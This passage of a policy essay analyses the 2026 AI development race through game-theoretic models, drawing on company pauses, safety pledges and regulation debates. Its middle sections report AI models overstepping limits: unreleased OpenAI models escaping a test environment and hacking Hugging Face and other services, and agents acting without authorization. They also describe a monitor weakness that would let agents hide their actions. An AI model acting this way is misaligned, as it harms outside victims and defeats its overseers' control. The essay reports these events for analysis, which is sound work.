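|---|---|---|
| Training to follow instructions | Pays for itself | Strong for early models, where raters clearly preferred the result; weaker for today's |
| Training for honesty and careful judgment | Probably pays for itself | Moderate for better behavior and health advice, from one developer; the effect on other skills is unclear |
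| Keeping agents within their authorized scope | Probably pays for itself | Weak; no sales data |
| Weapons filters, for the general public | Nearly neutral | Moderate; Anthropic's own data from real use |
| Interpretability | Neutral | Moderate for probes, weak for the rest |
| Testing before release | Neutral for the product, but costs time | Weak; depends on the length of the delay |
| Weapons filters and refusals, for chemists and biologists | Costs | Moderate; two tests of Anthropic's systems |
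| Training reasoning models to refuse | Costs | Moderate; several studies of open models, with losses that vary by method |
| Automated fixes for single faults | Costs some skill at following instructions | Moderate; consistent across ten fixes, but only in small models |

As the bank example showed, competition rewards developers only for safety that customers will pay for. Most of the safety work in the table that reduces usefulness protects people other than the customers.

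Lowering the cost of a safety filter can still affect whether developers keep it. A developer that drops a filter adding 23 percent to its computing costs gains a real advantage over a rival that keeps one. If the filter adds less than 1 percent, dropping it gains almost nothing, and even a small fine or a slight fear of disaster could persuade the developer to keep it.

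## How AI companies have behaved under competition

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that monitoring its most capable models for dangerous behavior takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. With a fixed supply of chips, that leaves room for about 17 percent less of this activity, a much larger overhead than that of Anthropic's latest weapons filter. OpenAI also announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks. Developers that cared only about winning would have little reason to monitor their models this way or pause part of their training. But OpenAI and its rivals kept releasing new models in the same months, and a company can slow down for reasons other than fear of a catastrophe.

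### The race in late 2026

Elon Musk's xAI raised $20 billion in one round to build infrastructure and develop AI, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, and Anthropic's share sale brought in four times as much. High costs make the race a game of Chicken only if a second developer would lose money. Investors who put these sums into companies with several strong rivals apparently expect more than one of them to profit. Disaster risk aside, a race in which more than one developer can profit is a Deadlock. The investments are weak evidence for this, because some investors may be betting that their company will take the whole market.

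Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate progress and that other companies will struggle to catch up. That would fit Naudé and Dimitri's prediction that few teams compete seriously. But Google has not behaved like a company that is dropping out. An unsigned blog post, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and Google claims that the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents.

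Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He was explaining why a six-week delay was a real sacrifice, so he had a reason to make the gap between US companies sound small. The figure for China is easier to believe, because a short lead weakens his case that the United States has time to slow down.

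In Armstrong's model, the leader of a close race has little room for safety only because even the smallest lead decides who wins. So far, small leads have decided little commercially. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* points out that leading a public benchmark is not the same as earning revenue, and that a business may prefer a cheaper AI model. In October, for example, Anthropic released a model that it said cost about 75 percent less to run than its predecessor.

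That could change if AI systems take over much of the work of building their successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, because the company with the best system would then also improve fastest. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that about 80 percent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. If the central estimate is right, a three-month lead now represents as much progress as a six-month lead did a year ago. Companies that expect this to continue will see the race as more decisive than it appears in today's market.

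A lag of 6 to 12 months is short enough for imitation to matter, but imitation leads to a game of Chicken only if the follower gains much more than the leader loses. Amodei doesn't seem to think it does. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and stop competitors from stealing leading models or training their own on those models' answers without permission. Some of this concern is about national security rather than customers, but either way he expects copying to hurt the leader, which fits a Prisoner's Dilemma or a coordination game better than Chicken.

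The gap between what companies have and what they release is harder to measure. Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026 and did not announce its existence until April. Mythos therefore stayed hidden for roughly two months, whereas in the earlier example of a fast-moving industry, cheating on a pacing agreement became worthwhile when a new capability could be hidden from rivals for a little under six. But a company that stops releasing models while it continues to train them widens this gap, so holding back releases can make it harder for rivals to trust each other about development.

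In the model behind that example, systems are harmless until release, but in July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Since 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy on dangerous capabilities, has allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to make it only if it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

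Under weakest-link risk, matching a careless rival is a best response. A clause that lets a company do this also resembles the conditional strategies in the evolutionary models. If every company had such a clause, all could stay careful indefinitely, but a single careless release might lower standards throughout the industry. A rival that fears a disaster would have a reason not to be the first to release carelessly.

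In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. It wants the new version to cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes growing scrutiny of OpenAI and its competitors after models escaped their safeguards during testing. A rule triggered by competitors' releases would not have helped against the Hugging Face attack, which involved only OpenAI's own unreleased models.

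In February 2026, Anthropic released a new safety policy that dropped its pledge to pause. *When AI builds itself*, which the company published four months later, warned that fully self-improving AI might increase the risk of humans losing control. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, called for a mechanism for developers and governments to slow or pause development together.

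Tech Trenches dismisses Anthropic's offer to slow down if every rival does the same, arguing that at least one rival never will. In a Prisoner's Dilemma this criticism is correct, and Anthropic gives up nothing by making the offer. But in a Stag Hunt, a developer that sincerely wants to hold back would make the same offer, because it would be worse off holding back alone. Readers therefore cannot tell from the offer's wording whether Anthropic is sincere.

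The companies' written rules have also been a poor guide to their behavior. Anthropic delayed a major training run in November, nine months after it gave up its pledge to pause, and it did so without waiting for every rival to agree.

### Four cases of restraint

The following table shows the main occasions in 2026 when Anthropic or OpenAI held back a model or its training.

| Dates | Company | What it held back | Stated reason |
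|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of Mythos | Its skill at finding software vulnerabilities |
| Two weeks, announced August 18 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
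| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next flagship model | A higher standard of security and alignment |

Keeping Mythos off the market cost Anthropic revenue. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Armstrong's model predicts this of a leader, which can take as many safety precautions as its lead allows. But a company whose product helped criminals break into hospitals or banks would also face lawsuits and lose customers, so Anthropic might have made the same decision without any fear of a wider catastrophe. Describing a model as too powerful to sell also had some advertising value. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that some researchers were already wary of this pattern in June.

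Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents involving its own models. The company has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Even a company with no rivals might stop to repair a system that attacks outsiders, since the victims can sue and customers may leave. The expected cost of another incident works like the fines discussed earlier. Once the company repairs the fault, this cost falls and racing becomes worthwhile again. This is consistent with OpenAI's pauses, which were both short and ended when the company was satisfied with its repairs.

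Fear of shared harm may also have contributed. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold after the two weeks ended, partly because of what Astra might be able to do. OpenAI said the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But smaller training runs and product work continued, which limited rivals' opportunity to catch up.

A third possibility is that OpenAI expected regulation and wanted to fix its faults before inspectors arrived. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) noted in August that the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had also proposed an industry body to test them. The government had already intervened in June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two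 newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. Competition may have made OpenAI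 hurry, or the company may simply have trusted its own engineers.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is also hard to interpret. An agent that strays outside its authorized scope is both dangerous to the public and a bad product, so OpenAI could have had safety or commercial reasons for shelving it.

### The September pledges

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety could keep up. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

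Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", which doesn't commit xAI to anything. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

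Amodei opposed earlier proposals for a pause. He thought they made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the pacing models, this means safety can advance faster, which makes pacing more attractive even if the danger and the rivals' payoffs stay the same. His change of mind therefore does not necessarily mean he considers his rivals more cooperative. He also cites the Hugging Face attack and the faster progress caused by AI's role in its own development as reasons for greater concern.

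Any company can endorse pacing, whatever it intends, so admitting evaluators is better evidence of intent. A company would want METR's staff in its offices if it hoped to reassure its rivals, but not if it planned to break an agreement secretly. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That payment gives Accenture a reason to keep its client happy. The magazine also questions METR's independence. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, one of METR's funders, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister.

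Evaluators can make restraint visible without making it profitable, so they help more in a coordination game than in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A company might also accept evaluators to impress customers or to influence the rules it expects governments to impose.

Companies kept releasing new products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, Sonnet 5.5 less than a week later and Haiku 5.5 on October 7, the day OpenAI began rolling out a new version of ChatGPT. These releases show that nobody was willing to give up much current business, but they do not prove that the pledges were empty. Companies had probably trained the models before September, and Amodei had asked them to take more time over safety, not to stop selling.

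### Governments

At the White House on September 29, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. Amodei later wrote that it recommended that the whole industry take steps similar to his embedded evaluators. By the end of November, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Like the evaluators, an unenforced accord could still help if the race is a coordination game.

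Alberto reports that President Trump refused to support a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance and hold back China's AI. That reaction is understandable, since Amodei wanted to combine a slower race with tighter controls on the chips China can buy. To a Chinese official, this might look like a plan to lengthen the American lead before negotiating.

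The two governments did agree to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could reduce the risk of war by keeping either side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither side would learn from it how fast the other was developing AI.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, so an American slowdown alone would not be enough. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have the preferences of a player in a Stag Hunt. They would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, they would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing.

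### Anthropic's delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, announced a six-week delay in training Anthropic's next flagship model. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, the delay did not follow an incident. Amodei presented it as a way to meet a higher standard. At the pace METR measured, six weeks of progress equals about twelve weeks of the previous year's progress, or 8 to 18 weeks across METR's full range. The actual loss is smaller because Anthropic continued smaller-scale research.

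Some of the work during the delay protects Anthropic as much as anyone else. According to UA.News, the company fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computers to make the models harder to steal. A developer that cared only about winning would also want to stop a rival from stealing its best model. The alignment work is harder to explain by competitive self-interest, although customers want well-behaved models too.

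In the prospectus for its share sale, filed on October 26, Anthropic disclosed that it had put off training a new model "for more than a month". The filing is the best evidence for the delay, which outsiders cannot check because they never saw the original schedule and will not see when training starts. Tech Trenches, which otherwise treats the announcement as marketing, accepts that the schedule probably changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

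Anthropic's share price is poor evidence of what it cost the company to delay training its latest AI model. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but the prospectus had disclosed the delay five weeks earlier. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares.

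Anthropic's second voluntary measure gives a better idea of how its restraint depends on its rivals. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the wait his company has adopted alone. This difference is consistent with the idea that a developer loses less from restraint when its rivals share it, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. But it is also consistent with a company wanting credit for a small sacrifice and doubting that Congress would act.

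Amodei's account of the "race to the top" suggests that rivals can copy safety measures to compete for staff, even without fear of disaster. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but thinks that applicants might exaggerate how much they care about a practice to fit in. He also objects that Anthropic draws its competitors into a faster race for superintelligence along with the race to the top. Amodei acknowledges part of this problem, noting that the leading company has the most influence over safety but also speeds up the whole field.

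### Regulation and its costs to competitors

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. Developers would prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. The proposal included no numbers, dates or means of enforcement. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said in an interview that week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

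Companies may ask for rules either to escape the pressure to cut safety or to burden smaller competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, accused Amodei of the second motive, according to Ya Libnan. Sacks argued that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs, which a large laboratory can absorb much more easily than the many businesses that build small custom models.

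This objection is too broad if the law covers only developers at or near the frontier, as Amodei proposes, because most small businesses would be exempt. It applies better to a company trying to reach the frontier, which would face the same testing and 60-to-90-day wait as the existing companies but have much less money. Those costs could make racing unprofitable for a newcomer, as in the market-entry games, and leave the existing companies with fewer competitors.

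In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei rejects letting companies use compliance with regulation as a defense against lawsuits, and wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. This suggests that he doesn't want regulation mainly as a legal shield. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had been promoting a draft bill to Congress in October that would have overridden some state safety rules. The bill would have allowed the government to ask a court to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Anthropic later said it would revise the part about state rules, and in a November essay Amodei proposed letting states go further than federal law in most areas. Both versions are consistent with real concern about safety, but the October draft was much less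 demanding.

### What leaders and staff believe about the danger

Developers' choices depend more on the danger they perceive than on the actual danger. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* collects some of their public estimates. Amodei and Musk have each put the chance of a disaster at 10 percent or more. Altman has called it "not zero", and Hassabis has called it "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis also signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

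In that post's model, with a 10 percent risk of disaster, mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if a disaster is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. At a 2 percent risk, which would also be "not zero", it must be at least 49 times as bad. Amodei's and Musk's statements therefore fit a coordination game on fairly modest assumptions, while Altman's and Hassabis's leave open whether the race is one. The surveys used by Roussel and colleagues suggest that estimates of 10 percent or more are also common among AI researchers.

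But each developer may think that the danger comes mainly from its rivals. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first. Suppose two developers each believe that their own system has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster and the other's has a 20 percent chance, and that a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. With the value of winning set to 1, the model gives these payoffs:

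| Each developer's beliefs | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems carry a 12.5% risk | −0.25 | 0 | −1.13 | −2 | Coordination game |
| Own system 5%, rival's 20% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.05 | −2.6 | Prisoner's Dilemma |

The average risk is 12.5 percent in both rows. Neither developer wants to race against a rival that holds back if they think they are equally careful, but both do if each thinks it is the more careful one, in which case at least one of them must be mistaken. Leaders' public estimates of the overall danger may therefore be of little use for working out which game they are in, unless the leaders also reveal how much safer they think they are than their competitors.

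Employees can be more worried than their leaders. According to Ya Libnan, many at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some want to stop training new ones. Both companies compete for researchers, so executives have a self-interested reason to address these worries even if they don't share them. Public opinion could add to the pressure through elections and laws. In a February 2026 Pew survey cited by *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent thought too slowly.

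### Why one company's pause does not identify the game

A pause shows that a company preferred restraint at that moment, given its beliefs about its rivals. The games differ in what the company would have done if it had held different beliefs, and a pause does not show that. For each game, the next table gives a reason to pause and the response to expect from a rival that sees the pause and has no special reason of its own to stop.

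| Game | Why a company might pause | Rival's best response |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | An incident temporarily makes racing too costly for it | Race |
| Chicken | It expects its rival to race | Race |
| Stag Hunt | It expects its rival to pause too | Pause |

Rivals' responses can help identify a Stag Hunt, but they cannot distinguish a Prisoner's Dilemma from Chicken. To tell those two apart, researchers would need to know whether a company holds back or races after it learns that a rival is racing.

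Even when several companies slow down together, they may not be responding to each other. The Hugging Face attack alarmed the whole industry at once, and Amodei urged every leading company to act as if it had been responsible. If several then became more careful, each might have been reacting to the attack. Expected regulation would also give each company its own reason to slow down.

A delay that affects only one company and does not follow an incident is a better test, and Anthropic's comes closest. Its competitors could have read about it in the prospectus from late October. OpenAI responded on November 30 by proposing future limits, with no timetable. This is weak evidence against a Stag Hunt in which one company's restraint is enough to persuade the others. But six weeks may be too short to affect a rival's plans, and a competitor that could not verify the delay had little reason to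 match it.
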